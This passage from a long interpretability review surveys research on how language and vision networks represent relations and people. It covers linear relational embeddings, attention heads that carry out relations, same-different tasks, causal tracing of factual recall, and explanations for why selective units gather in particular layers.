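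o ≈ βWs + b.

W is a matrix that describes how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. The team computed it from the model, averaging over eight example facts. The vector b is the same for every subject, and β is a scaling factor (2.25 for GPT-J). It is needed because W alone makes the changes too small.

The team tested 47 relations on three models, mainly GPT-J. They call the formula faithful when its top answer for a new subject matches the model's. Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations. It was below 6% for the relation between companies and their chief executives, although GPT-J could name the right person for 69 companies. Liu and colleagues' method selects 3,000 neurons for every relation, including this one, so a list of neurons for a relation doesn't mean the model computes it in a simple way.

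Running the formula backwards gives a causal test. To make the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet" when asked what Miles Davis plays, the team calculated the change in s that should turn one answer into the other, roughly

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o),

where o′ is the vector that leads to "guitar". They added Δs to the residual stream at "Davis" and let the model run on. For almost all relations, the success rate of these edits was higher than the formula's faithfulness.

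The formula can also recover a fact that the model doesn't output. GPT-J almost always repeats a false statement, such as that England's capital is Oslo, if the prompt already contains it twice. In tests with such prompts, the formula, applied to the subject, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time, compared with 2% for the model itself.

How well the formula worked depended heavily on the layer from which the team took s. For the sport a person plays, it worked with s from layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J's 28, but faithfulness fell sharply when s came from later layers. The drop disappeared when the team removed "plays the sport of" from the prompt, so that the answer came straight after the name. They suggest that later layers discard facts about the subject to predict the next word, which in the original prompt is "plays".

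In layers 7–17, the vector for the subject contains the answer in usable form. The formula covers everything the model does from a given layer to the end, so it can't show where in that span the model uses the relation. The range is therefore not a second observation of what Liu and colleagues found in middle-layer neurons.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, later repeated the test on 28 of the relations with OLMo-3-7B, an open model. The results again varied widely, from 7.5% for fathers to 87.5% for capitals. They then used a similar calculation, with no information about the relation, to find what the model associates with each subject in the neutral prompt "… is known for". The formula tended to be more faithful for relations where the model's own answers ranked higher among these associations (rank correlation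 0.74). In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69.

So whether a relation is "linear" depends largely on how strongly the model associates its subjects with the answers. These associations are a less reliable guide when a relation has very few or very many possible answers. The formula can succeed despite weak associations when there are only two possible answers, as for the gender of a first name, and it does worse than the associations predict when there are hundreds, as for parents and chief executives.

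Rohweder and colleagues also found out which part of the formula carries the relation by taking pairs of relations with the same subjects and combining the constant b from one with the subject part, βWs, from the other. For the capital and the largest city, they used 22 countries where the two are different.

| Relation that supplied b | Subjects | Correct with its own βWs | Correct with βWs from the paired relation | Correct with b alone |
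|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position in a sport | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The constant for "capital" still produced capitals when combined with the subject part from "largest city". Much of what distinguishes one relation from another is therefore in a single vector, a pattern over thousands of numbers rather than one neuron.

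The dataset has flaws that affect several of these results. Hernandez and colleagues score only the first token of an answer, and Rohweder and colleagues found that 61% of the mothers' names and 58% of the fathers' names share their first token with another name in the set. For universities, the model's answer to 54 of 91 questions was just "University". Liu and colleagues check two tokens, which should help with first names but not with answers that begin "University of", though they didn't use the university relation. Some subjects are also ambiguous. For example, OLMo-3-7B associated the star "rho01 Cnc" with machining, because CNC also refers to computer-controlled manufacturing. Rohweder and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Valer and others in which how linear a relation was depended on the model, the layer and the phrasing.

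### Attention heads that carry out a relation

Each attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. A head picks out earlier tokens, transforms what it finds there and adds the result to the residual stream at the current token. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, worked out what the heads do from the weights alone. For each head they calculated

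M = E W U,

where E contains the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary, W is the head's transformation, and U converts a vector into a score for every possible next token. The entry of M for "France" and "Paris" shows how strongly the head promotes "Paris" when it reads "France".

Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if, for at least 15% of known pairs, the right answer is among the tokens the head promotes most (the top ten in most of the models). They chose this threshold partly by comparing against heads with random weights. They tested 20 relations in six models. The relations included facts, such as the capitals and languages of countries, as well as grammar, translation and simple operations such as copying a name.

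The method uses no prompts, so the wording of a question can't affect these heads' scores, whereas the possible effect of wording is the weak point of the neuron study. The heads also affect the model's answers. The table gives the share of correct answers in Pythia 12B after removing up to 150 heads.

| Relation | All heads intact | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
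| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Country to language | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Noun to pronoun | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Copying a word | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Removing the heads for capitals barely changed accuracy on other relations (0.89 before, 0.90 after), so the effect was very specific. The heads for comparatives were less specific, since removing them lowered accuracy on other tasks from 0.92 to 0.63. The drops were often smaller in the Llama-3.1 models, but for 9 of 11 relations they still exceeded those in both controls.

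In all six models, most of the relation heads were in the middle and upper layers. Elhelo and Geva acknowledge that the method probably misses heads in the early layers, because it assumes that the residual stream already encodes words the same way the output does. The starting vectors in E also lack whatever the early MLPs add to a subject before it reaches a head, although the scores agreed well with what most heads did in real sentences.

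Scores for each relation varied gradually across many heads, rather than being high in a small set and low in the rest, and one head often served several relations. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the heads that implemented any relation covered more than one category (for example, grammar and facts), compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B.

A head of this kind also functions differently from the neurons that Liu and colleagues looked for. When it attends to "France", it promotes "Paris" whatever the question is. Some other part of the model has to detect that the question is about a capital, and relation neurons could be that part. The heads and the neurons therefore probably carry out different steps, and there is no reason to expect them to be in the same layers.

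### "Same" and "different" in images

In an image, the relation is between things in view, such as two identical shapes or two people facing each other. Most research on visual relations tests whether a relation is decodable, which means a simple classifier can read it from all of a layer's units together. A relation can be decodable even if no single unit is selective for it. Suppose 400 units each have a d′ of only 0.1 for "same" against "different" and their variation is independent. None of them would pass a selectivity threshold of 0.65, but together they have a d′ of 0.1 × √400 = 2, which is enough to classify about 84% of images correctly.

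Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, give the most detailed account of where a vision network compares two objects. They took vision transformers pretrained on large image collections and trained them further on pictures of simple coloured shapes. In one task, the network had to classify whether two objects matched in both shape and colour. In a harder task, it had to classify whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did.

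CLIP's 12-layer vision transformer processed images in two stages. In the first half of the network, image patches mostly attended to other patches of the same object. Around layer 6, attention shifted fairly abruptly, mainly to patches outside the object. Attention between the two objects in a pair peaked at layer 6 in the simple task and at layer 5 in the harder one, where attention between the pairs came in later layers.

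The early layers held shape and colour separately. The team could replace an object's colour in the residual stream without disturbing its shape, and the network's answer changed as if the object had been the new colour. From layer 5 onwards, these replacements worked no better than chance, presumably because the network had already made the comparison.

The harder task requires the network to classify each pair as matching or different before comparing the results. A linear classifier could decode these intermediate results almost perfectly from about layer 5 onward. The team then added the classifier's direction for "different" to the residual stream of a matching pair to test whether the network would treat the pair as different. This worked reliably at layer 5 but not in deeper layers.

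The relation was decodable in more than half of the layers, but changing it affected the answer in a much narrower range of layers. Plotted by layer, decodability would form a plateau, while causal effect would peak near the middle. Neither measure gives the number of units selective for "same", because the relation was represented as a direction that can involve every coordinate of the residual stream.

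It is still somewhat unclear how abstract this comparison is. When the team replaced the shape or colour information with new vectors, the network still compared them correctly if they were sums of vectors it had seen, and to some extent if they were blends, but it failed if they were random. Not every network shows the two-stage pattern. DINOv2, another pretrained vision transformer, gave similar results, but the pattern was absent in a DINO model trained on the harder task and in a network trained from scratch on the simple one.

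The stages seem to help. A network trained from scratch on the harder task was right on 50.1% of new images, no better than guessing. Adding two training goals, one that kept shape and colour separate and one that imposed the sequence of attention, raised its accuracy to 94.1%.

Convolutional networks have a longer history of difficulty with the same-different relation. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, found that these networks eventually failed when the images varied too much to memorise. Deeper networks did better, but *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023) describes work by Puebla and Bowers in which networks trained on one style of drawing misjudged the relation in drawings made of lines or arrows. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*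 (2025) reports success with meta-learning, in which a network trains on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly.

These failures matter in the search for selective units because a unit selective for "same" in one style of drawing may be responding to some visual regularity of that style. Testing it on new shapes in the same style would not reveal this.

### People facing each other

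Social relations are harder to define. *The effects of spatial relations and motion information in social scene perception* points out that some researchers use scenes of people doing something together, while others vary only the distance between two bodies and the direction they face. A unit could respond to facing bodies but not to interaction in general. For example, it might ignore two people carrying a table side by side.

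In *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, Qin and Isik (2025) tested how well over 350 vision networks capture people's judgements of social interactions. They used 250 silent three-second videos of two people. Volunteers had rated how much the people in each video were facing each other, communicating or acting together physically. For each network, Qin and Isik found the layer whose activations best predicted the ratings. They compared these predictions with ones based on the 3D positions of the people's joints, extracted from the videos with separate software.

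The joint positions predicted facing better than 99% of the networks, with a correlation 0.25 higher than the networks' average. They also predicted physical interaction better than 98% of the networks and communication better than 76%. Most of this advantage came from just 12 numbers, which give each person's position and facing direction in three dimensions. Adding those 12 numbers to a network's activations improved the prediction of facing for 99% of the networks, by 0.29 on average.

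The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, because with only 250 videos it is easier to fit a prediction to 12 numbers than to thousands of activations. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the same networks predicted ratings of scene size about as well as people agree with one another. *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same contrast between physical and social features. Most vision networks seem to represent facing direction poorly, at least in a form that a linear prediction can use.

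Information can evidently be present in a network without being linearly decodable from any of its layers. One network in the study, part of the software for extracting poses, outputs a description of bodies in three dimensions. Yet even its best internal layer predicted every rating worse than the average vision network did.

Brain imaging provides some evidence on depth. A talk in Vision Sciences Society's *Face and Body Perception* (2024) compared over 300 networks with brain responses to 200 videos of social scenes. Early layers best matched early visual areas, middle layers matched regions that include one selective for bodies, and later layers matched the superior temporal sulcus. *Social brain responses to natural scene images of social interactions* describes part of this sulcus as selectively active when people watch others interact. *High-level visual information underlies social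 and language processing in the STS* found that the last two layers of a vision model best explained activity in the regions for social interaction.

This suggests that social relations belong in the late layers, but the match was much poorer than for the brain's object-recognition pathway. The match could also come from anything that late layers and the superior temporal sulcus share, such as a response to particular actions or settings. The brain region may also depend on movement. Pitcher (2025), in *The Third Visual Pathway for Social Perception*, argues that it receives its input through a separate pathway for motion, and networks trained on still images learn nothing about motion. However, Qin and Isik averaged each person's pose over the whole video and still predicted the ratings well, so people may need little information about movement to judge these short clips.

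None of these studies counts the single units selective for "same", for facing bodies or for interaction. The middle-layer and late-layer results for images therefore can't be compared with the layer profiles for faces or for relation neurons.

A count of facing units would need careful controls. Swapping the left and right figures in a picture turns a face-to-face pair into a back-to-back pair without changing either body, but comparing responses to the two pictures is not enough. Suppose a unit adds 1 for a body on the left that faces right and 1 for a body on the right that faces left. It responds with 2 to a face-to-face pair, 1 when both people face the same way and 0 to a back-to-back pair, so it would be counted as a facing unit even though it responds to each body separately. Adding the face-to-face and back-to-back responses and subtracting the responses to the two same-direction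 pairs gives 2 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 0 for this unit, but a positive result for a unit that responds only to the face-to-face pair.

A unit that only sums separate responses to the two objects can't pass a test for "same" if the test uses matching pairs of more than one shape. To respond more to two circles than to a circle on the left and a square on the right, it must respond more to circles than to squares on the right. To respond more to two squares than to a square on the left and a circle on the right, it must do the opposite. It can't do both, so a unit that passes for many different shapes must be comparing the two objects in some way.

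## Why selective units gather in particular layers

Five explanations could account for the layer profiles. More than one may apply to the same peak, but each leads to a prediction that researchers can test.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Composition | Face units appear once a unit can take in enough of the face, so smaller faces should bring them forward |
| Training objective | A different training task should change the last layers most |
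| Architecture and random wiring | An untrained network of the same design should have much the same profile |
| Order of processing | Blocking a step should harm the result only in the layers where that step happens |
| Measurement | A different score or reading position should move the peak, although the network is the same |

### Composition

In a convolutional network, a unit can respond to a face only if its receptive field covers enough of the face. Earlier layers must also have turned the pixels into edges and patches that a kernel can combine into a pattern such as two eyes above a mouth. This takes several layers, so face units should be rare in the early layers and become common once the receptive field is wide enough.

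The counts in untrained AlexNets fit this explanation well. The share of face units rose tenfold between Conv2 and Conv3, where the receptive field widens from 51 to 99 pixels. In a trained network, Prince and colleagues weakened one layer's response to faces by switching off the face units in the layers before it, so later face units build on earlier ones.

However, composition explains why the share of selective units rises but not why it falls again near the end of a network. The untrained AlexNets also had no learned eye or mouth detectors to combine, which suggests that receptive field width matters more than the parts.

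An experiment with faces only 45 pixels wide, small enough to fit within a Conv2 unit's receptive field, could separate the effect of receptive-field width from that of the number of processing steps. The jump in the number of selective units should move from Conv3 to Conv2 if width is the limit, and stay at Conv3 if the number of steps is. The count would have to include only units whose receptive fields cover the face, because most of the others would receive only background.

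### Training objective

Training adjusts weights to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the output is. The last layers affect the output most directly, so they should keep mainly the information used to produce it. This could explain why the share of face units falls in the late layers of Lu and Wang's ResNet-50, which has no "face" output class, but not in CLIP, though the two networks also differ in other ways.

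The explanation is also a little too flexible. In the AlexNet that Prince and colleagues trained without labels, selective units tended to become more common with depth. One can say that this network needed information about faces to tell pictures apart, but one could have explained a decrease just as plausibly. The explanation is testable only if the researcher specifies beforehand what the loss requires.

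Language models allow a cleaner test because changing the prompt can change what the model has to predict next without changing its weights. In Hernandez and colleagues' test of GPT-J, information about a person's sport faded from the late layers only when the answer did not immediately follow the name. This is good evidence that these layers drop information that isn't needed to predict the next word.

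### Architecture and random wiring

Some selectivity exists before training because a few units with random weights happen to match the rough layout of a face or the vector of a word. A language model receives a word's whole vector as input, so neurons can match it in the first layer. Later layers presumably make the match harder by adding information from other words. This explanation is similar to composition without the learning, since a unit can match an object by chance only if its input contains the whole object.

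The random-wiring explanation's prediction holds up fairly well for faces and words, but training changes more than this explanation implies. The profile of concept neurons in BLOOM was very different after 100,000 training steps. The preferences of untrained units in Prince and colleagues' AlexNet also did not hold for a second set of images. Random wiring can't explain why suppressing one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B damages recall of facts about Obama, because an untrained model has no facts to recall.

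### Order of processing in language models

To recall a fact, a model seems to join the pieces of the name, add information about the person or thing, bring in the relation and then extract the answer. If these steps happen in successive layers, neurons selective for people should appear in early layers and those selective for relations in middle layers.

Much of the evidence comes from causal tracing, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives an example with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". In a clean run, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers then add random noise to the vectors for the name's tokens, and the probability falls to 0.001. Finally, they run the noisy prompt again but restore one activation to its clean value. The importance of that activation is

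effect = P(Seattle, restored) − P(Seattle, noisy).

Repeating this for every layer and token maps where the information is. In GPT models, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* found a strong effect at the last token of the name, with exceptions such as "Madame de Montesson", where the decisive word was "Madame". When the researchers froze the MLPs at their noisy values, the last-token effect disappeared in the early layers but survived in later ones. So the MLPs seem to process the name mainly in fairly early layers.

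Causal tracing shows only roughly which layers matter. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* uses five by default. That is 18% of a 28-layer model, and nearly as many as the six layers that contain almost all the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) traced 100 entities and found strong effects in the middle layers at the last token of the name, mainly through MLPs, and in the last layers at the last token of the prompt. Even the middle-layer effects are deeper than the entity cells, but the tracing results are compatible with the cells' location if one neuron responds to the name and later MLPs add the facts.

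### Joining the pieces of a name

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) traced GPT-J and found that attention in the earliest layers also has a strong effect at the last token of a name, probably because the model is joining the name's tokens into a unit, a process called detokenisation. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) attributes the idea to work from 2022 and shows that some aspects of the process can be seen in a model's weights without running it.

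*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found indirect evidence that early layers join tokens into words and names. In these layers, the last token of a long word or name loses information about the tokens before it. The paper uses this loss to recover the model's implicit vocabulary. One list of recovered items includes "reticulum" and "all that apply", but also many scraps of code, so the loss does not reliably mark meaningful units. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes this vocabulary as "soft" because the model combines several vectors to represent a word and may retrieve the word in more than one layer.

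In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) give the most precise account. They took words that Llama-2-7B normally reads as one token and split them in two. The model reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or", but it reconstructs "error" badly from "err" and "or". They ran both splits, replaced one component's output in the failed run with its output from the successful run, and measured how far this moved the failed run towards representing "poor".

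Replacing the attention output in layer 1 (the second layer) closed 53% of the gap, more than replacing any other single component. Before that layer, the second token contained no usable information about the first. For pairs that share their first token instead, such as "folder" and "food", replacing the attention output made almost no difference, while replacing the layer-1 MLP output closed 53%. So attention brings in information about the earlier token, and the MLP combines it with the current one.

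This fits one of the entity-cell results. All 16 of the top neurons that Yona and colleagues found in layer 0 failed their ablation filter, and a neuron that early probably has little information about the rest of the name. The comparison is loose because Busigin and Pinter studied a different model and only ordinary words that are single tokens.

The depth of this step also seems to depend on the architecture. Across twelve models, joining took one to five layers in those with rotary position encoding, which marks word order by rotating vectors inside attention, and five to ten in those that add a learned vector for each position. The models differ in other ways too, so the encoding may not be the only cause. Position encoding also can't explain why entity cells are deeper outside the Qwen family, since the other models that Yona and colleagues tested use rotary encoding too.

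### One prompt, step by step

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) follows the later steps in a 48-layer GPT-2 and in GPT-J, using, for each model, about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. One such prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", and the answer is "Apple".

At "Music", the last token of the name, the vector gradually comes to encode many things associated with the company. To measure this, the team decoded the vector into its 50 most likely words, leaving out common ones, and calculated the share that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share approached 50% in the upper layers. For "Iron Man", the decoded words included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". When the team switched off ten consecutive early MLPs at this token, the share at layer 40 of GPT-2 fell by about 88%. Switching off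 attention instead lowered it by less than 30%.

The model predicts the answer at the last token, "by", so information about the relation, ownership, has to reach that position. The team stopped "by" from attending to the words outside the name, in a few neighbouring layers at a time. In the most sensitive layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%.

The model then has to extract "Apple" from everything the vector at "Music" contains. Blocking attention from "by" to the name lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, and this effect appeared in later layers than the effect of blocking attention to the relation. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention layer wrote a vector to the last token that decoded to the final answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. When the name's own vector was decoded, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average,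 so attention does more than copy the most prominent word.

These experiments are better evidence for the order than a count of selective neurons would be, because blocking the same connection has an effect in some layers and not in others. The exact layers are somewhat uncertain, since information may have reached other tokens before the connection was blocked. Decoding a vector into words is also less reliable in early layers, which may make the information seem to build up more gradually than it does.

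The team fed attention in later layers an early version of the vectors for the words outside the name. The answer emerged in 5% of cases with the raw input vectors and in 59% with vectors taken after one layer, close to the normal 68%. The relation is therefore nearly ready at its own words after one layer, and the model moves it to the last token in the middle layers. Liu and colleagues' relation neurons may be in the middle layers because they respond to the relation after this transfer. If so, they should be much more active at the last token than at "owned". Liu and colleagues averaged over the whole prompt, so their results can't show this difference.

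### Newer tests of the order

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured the layer at which a model has finished processing a name. They froze the name's vector at one layer by copying it into all later layers, and looked for the earliest layer at which they could do this and still get a correct answer. On average this was layer 4.61 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 7.97 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, though for some facts it was as late as layer 15 or 20.

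One experiment tested which layers each fact needs. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", Merkel's vector followed a path through a few chosen layers, while the other layers received activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the other layers. The average fact needed about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen, and 79% of the Qwen paths skipped at least one layer.

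In about 80% of cases, a second, deeper set of layers could also do the same job. This set ended on average at layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. It is unclear whether the models ever use these deeper layers in normal operation, but they show that a process can happen in layers other than the one where it usually happens.

These findings support an early stage for names, but not a single layer where the model retrieves a fact. They also cast some doubt on the idea that the model identifies the person first. Hochman and colleagues tried to decode the full name from the vector at each step and succeeded on only 12.9% of Llama's main paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. This test is demanding, because a vector could identify a person even if the model can't produce the full name from it.

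The later steps overlap more than the "Beats Music" example suggests. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes attention heads that attend to the relation and promote many answers of the right type, largely regardless of the subject. For a question about a capital, such a head might promote many capitals. The relation therefore contributes directly to the answer, as well as guiding what the model extracts from the name. Preliminary results suggest that this is less true of larger models.

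The components that matter most may also differ between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, applied causal tracing to 17 models. In GPT and Llama models, the early MLPs had the strongest effect at the end of the name, but in Qwen models early attention did. A DeepSeek model behaved like Qwen, but it is built on Qwen, so it adds little independent evidence. Corrupting the attention output in the critical Qwen layers hardly reduced the effect, but a stronger intervention, setting the output to zero over five layers, confirmed that attention was important.

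This is surprising because the clearest entity cells are MLP neurons in a Qwen model. Both results could hold if attention in Qwen does most of the combining of the parts of a name, so that only a few MLP neurons are needed to respond to the combined name. The models also differ in size, with 1.5 billion parameters in Choe and colleagues' main Qwen test and about 7 billion in Yona and colleagues' model.

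### Overlapping codes in the first layers

Even if names belong in the early layers, there may not be neurons dedicated to them there. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used sparse probing, which trains a classifier to detect a feature from only k neurons. If the classifier succeeds with k = 1, a single neuron separates the feature from the comparison cases. They tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

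In the early layers, many neurons almost perfectly distinguished a phrase such as "social security" from other phrases containing "social" or "security", but on a wider range of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three of these neurons gave nearly perfect separation. This works because only one phrase can end at any given token. If each neuron responds to a random 1% of phrases, all three respond together to only about one phrase in a million.

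Some neurons in the middle layers seemed dedicated to one thing, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. Removing the French neuron from the smallest model raised its prediction error on French by 8%, while removing one such neuron from the largest model raised the error by only 0.2%. Gurnee and colleagues estimate from patterns in the weights that overlapping codes are much more common in the first quarter of the layers than in the rest.

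The entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B are in the first 21% of the layers, where sparse probing suggests neurons should have many unrelated uses. But Yona and colleagues' search could not have detected them. A neuron that responds to "Barack Obama" and to a hundred unrelated phrases would still score highly if none of those phrases were among the 399 generic prompts.

Nor does it help that nearly every name had a different top neuron. The first six layers contain 113,664 MLP neurons. If each of the 200 names were assigned one at random, the expected number of pairs sharing a neuron would be

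(200 × 199 / 2) / 113,664 ≈ 0.18.

So different names would rarely share a neuron even if every neuron responded to hundreds of different things. The lack of sharing rules out neurons that respond to all famous names, but it doesn't rule out an overlapping code.

The activation experiment is harder to explain this way. In an overlapping code, extra neurons should help resolve the ambiguity, yet activating up to five neurons instead of one helped with only one more name. But the experiment started from a vector that already indicated some entity, and it pushed the neuron far beyond its normal range. In that setting, a neuron with many uses could still indicate Obama unambiguously if none of its other uses involved an entity.

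Some famous people may also have dedicated neurons. Gurnee and colleagues cite work on small artificial networks in which common, important features get their own neurons and rarer ones share neurons. They also found that single neurons represent facts about people only in large enough models. Yona and colleagues used popular names in a model slightly larger than any Gurnee and colleagues tested.

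Running the Obama neuron on hundreds of millions of words of ordinary text would help settle the question. The sample should cover the whole range of activations, because the strongest ones can be misleading. One Pythia neuron has many uses, but 16 of its 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens were on German words beginning with "Schönhe".

### Enrichment neurons

The step that adds information to a name may be visible in the weights. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) used cosine similarity to compare the direction each MLP neuron reads with the direction it writes. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. An enrichment neuron writes in roughly the direction it detects, and a depletion neuron writes in roughly the opposite direction.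 Because the match is never exact, an enrichment neuron can add related information. It might, for example, detect "Ireland" and write "Dublin".

In all 12 models tested, enrichment was most common in the early-middle layers, and the last layers tended towards depletion. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote along a direction they also read, rising to as much as half in layers 7–11 of 28. Most of these were "conditional" enrichment neurons, which strengthen one direction only when the gate detects another.

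Gerstner and Schütze suggest that these neurons add the information that Geva and colleagues found at the end of a name. They have not yet tested this by switching the neurons off, and there is reason to doubt it. Geva and colleagues worked with GPT-2 and GPT-J, which have no gates, and earlier research found that depletion neurons in GPT-2 are mostly in the earlier layers. GPT-2 can evidently add information to names without the weight pattern that Gerstner and Schütze describe.

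The other is timing. In Llama 3.1 8B, Hochman and colleagues found that the name's vector was usually ready by about layer 5, before the layers where enrichment neurons are most common in Llama-3.2-3B. These are different models, and the later layers may add facts that a particular question doesn't need. Still, switching off the enrichment neurons before and after that point separately would be a better test than switching them all off together. The late depletion neurons fit the training-objective explanation, since they could remove information that isn't needed to predict the next word.

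### Measurement

A peak can also result from the method used to find it, because the score, the threshold, the token position and the width of the layers can each create or move one. Changing the method on the same network should reveal such effects, as it did for the face units in Lado and Dobs's VGG-16 and the culture-sensitive neurons in LLaVA.

The choice of method can also affect which layers a causal experiment identifies. Hochman and colleagues searched for backup routes by giving the unused layers activations from another entity. When they used a neutral replacement instead, the average end of the backup routes in Llama moved from layer 14 to layer 18, but the number of layers on each route hardly changed. They suspect that the conflicting information from the other entity had forced the model to finish earlier.

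The choice of comparison can also change what a peak represents. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to particular kinds of athlete, but most of these turned out to respond to anything about the sport, and the supposed hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. A layer profile of these "athlete neurons" would mostly have shown where units selective for sports appear.

The way selectivity is measured probably does not fully explain why selective units gather in particular layers. In the same model, blocking attention to the relation affects different layers than blocking attention to the name, although both tests use the same method and neither uses a selectivity score. The early peak for entity cells is more likely to be a product of measurement, because the stability score favours neurons whose input changes little from prompt to prompt.

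### Why names come early and faces late

Units selective for people appear early in language models and late in vision networks, most likely because the two kinds of network receive people in different forms. A name is already close to a symbol, since its tokens have learned vectors before the first layer, and a language model needs only a few steps to combine them. A face is input as thousands of pixels, none of which indicates a person by itself, so a vision network has to build a representation of the face before it can respond to whose face it is. This explanation is an inference, because the studies of names and faces used different networks, units and scores.

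In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) ran the closest existing test, using models that combine a vision encoder with a language model. They trained a classifier at each layer of the language model to identify which of 50 kinds of thing a picture showed. Accuracy was poor until the middle-to-late layers in three LLaVA models, but high from the start in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

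Recognition in LLaVA's middle layers seems to come too late for the early MLPs that add facts to a name. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered 19% of factual questions about things it had recognized in pictures, while its original language model answered 30% when given the name in text. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B the figures were 28% and 30%. Venhoff and colleagues then took questions that only the text model had answered correctly and copied its early MLP outputs for the name into the LLaVA models. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions.

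In all five models, a vision encoder processed the pixels before the language model received them, so this result does not clearly support the contrast between symbols and pixels. The delay in LLaVA therefore probably reflects a poor translation from the encoder to the language model. Qwen2.5-VL had far more training on pictures and text together, which may have taught it to give its language model something closer to a symbol. The test pictures also showed ImageNet categories rather than particular people.

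The list of entity cells gives a small reason for caution about linking their depth to the assembly of names. Busigin and Pinter found that words split into three pieces took about three layers longer to assemble than words split into two, though each further piece added less than a layer. If entity cells depend on assembling the name, longer names should have deeper cells. In Yona and colleagues' list, the average layer is 2.06 for both the 16 people with single-word names and the 32 with longer names. The comparison is rough because some single words consist of several tokens, but the equal averages are what one would expect if the score favoured the first few layers regardless of the name.

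A better experiment would keep the model and the score fixed while making the reference to a person less like a symbol. It could refer to the same 50 people by name, by a name spelled out letter by letter, and by several descriptions, such as "the 44th president of the United States". If the form of the input determines depth, the peak should be deeper for spelled-out names than for names, and deepest for descriptions. If the stability score creates the early peak, the peak should stay in the first layers even for descriptions, where the last word, "States", barely helps identify the person. In that case, average precision across people, computed from the same activations, should give a different profile.

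The researcher could extend the test to faces by showing Qwen2.5-VL-7B photographs of the same people, with any writing covered, and counting layers from the start of the vision encoder. The language model in Qwen2.5-VL-7B comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the Obama neuron is still number 10,941 in layer 2. If that neuron still responds to Obama's name after the training on pictures, and also responds to his photograph, the encoder has probably turned the face into something the language model can process like a name.

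## What the units do and what this implies for representation

A unit that responds to faces may have no influence on a network's output, because its outgoing weights are close to zero or because later layers cancel what it adds. Researchers test for this influence by changing the unit's activation and observing the effect on the output.

### Testing the units a localiser finds

A thorough test has five steps:

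1. Find the units with one set of inputs and keep another set for the test.
2. Remove the units and measure how far the target ability falls, such as telling faces from objects.
3. Put them back, remove equally many random units from the same layers, and repeat this with many random draws.
4. Measure other abilities after every removal, to see whether the damage is specific.
5. Drive the units by raising their activations on inputs that don't contain the target, and see whether the network reports it anyway.

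Studies often weaken the third step by drawing random units from the whole network, as Liu and colleagues did. This skews the comparison because a unit's depth alone affects how much damage its removal does. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed units from three image classifiers and found that early layers were more sensitive than later ones in all three. Late units will therefore look less important than they are when compared with a network-wide sample, and early units will look more important than they are.

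*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses suitable controls in its study of "Rosetta neurons", which are neurons in one language model that match a neuron in another. Setting the 2,672 Rosetta neurons among the 36,864 MLP neurons of the small model Pythia-160M to zero made its predictions sharply worse. For comparison, the study used five random sets of other neurons, each with the same number of neurons in each layer as the Rosetta set. Five sets are enough to show a large gap, but even if the Rosetta set were no different from a random one, it would have a one in six chance of doing the most damage. With 99 random sets, that chance would be 1%.

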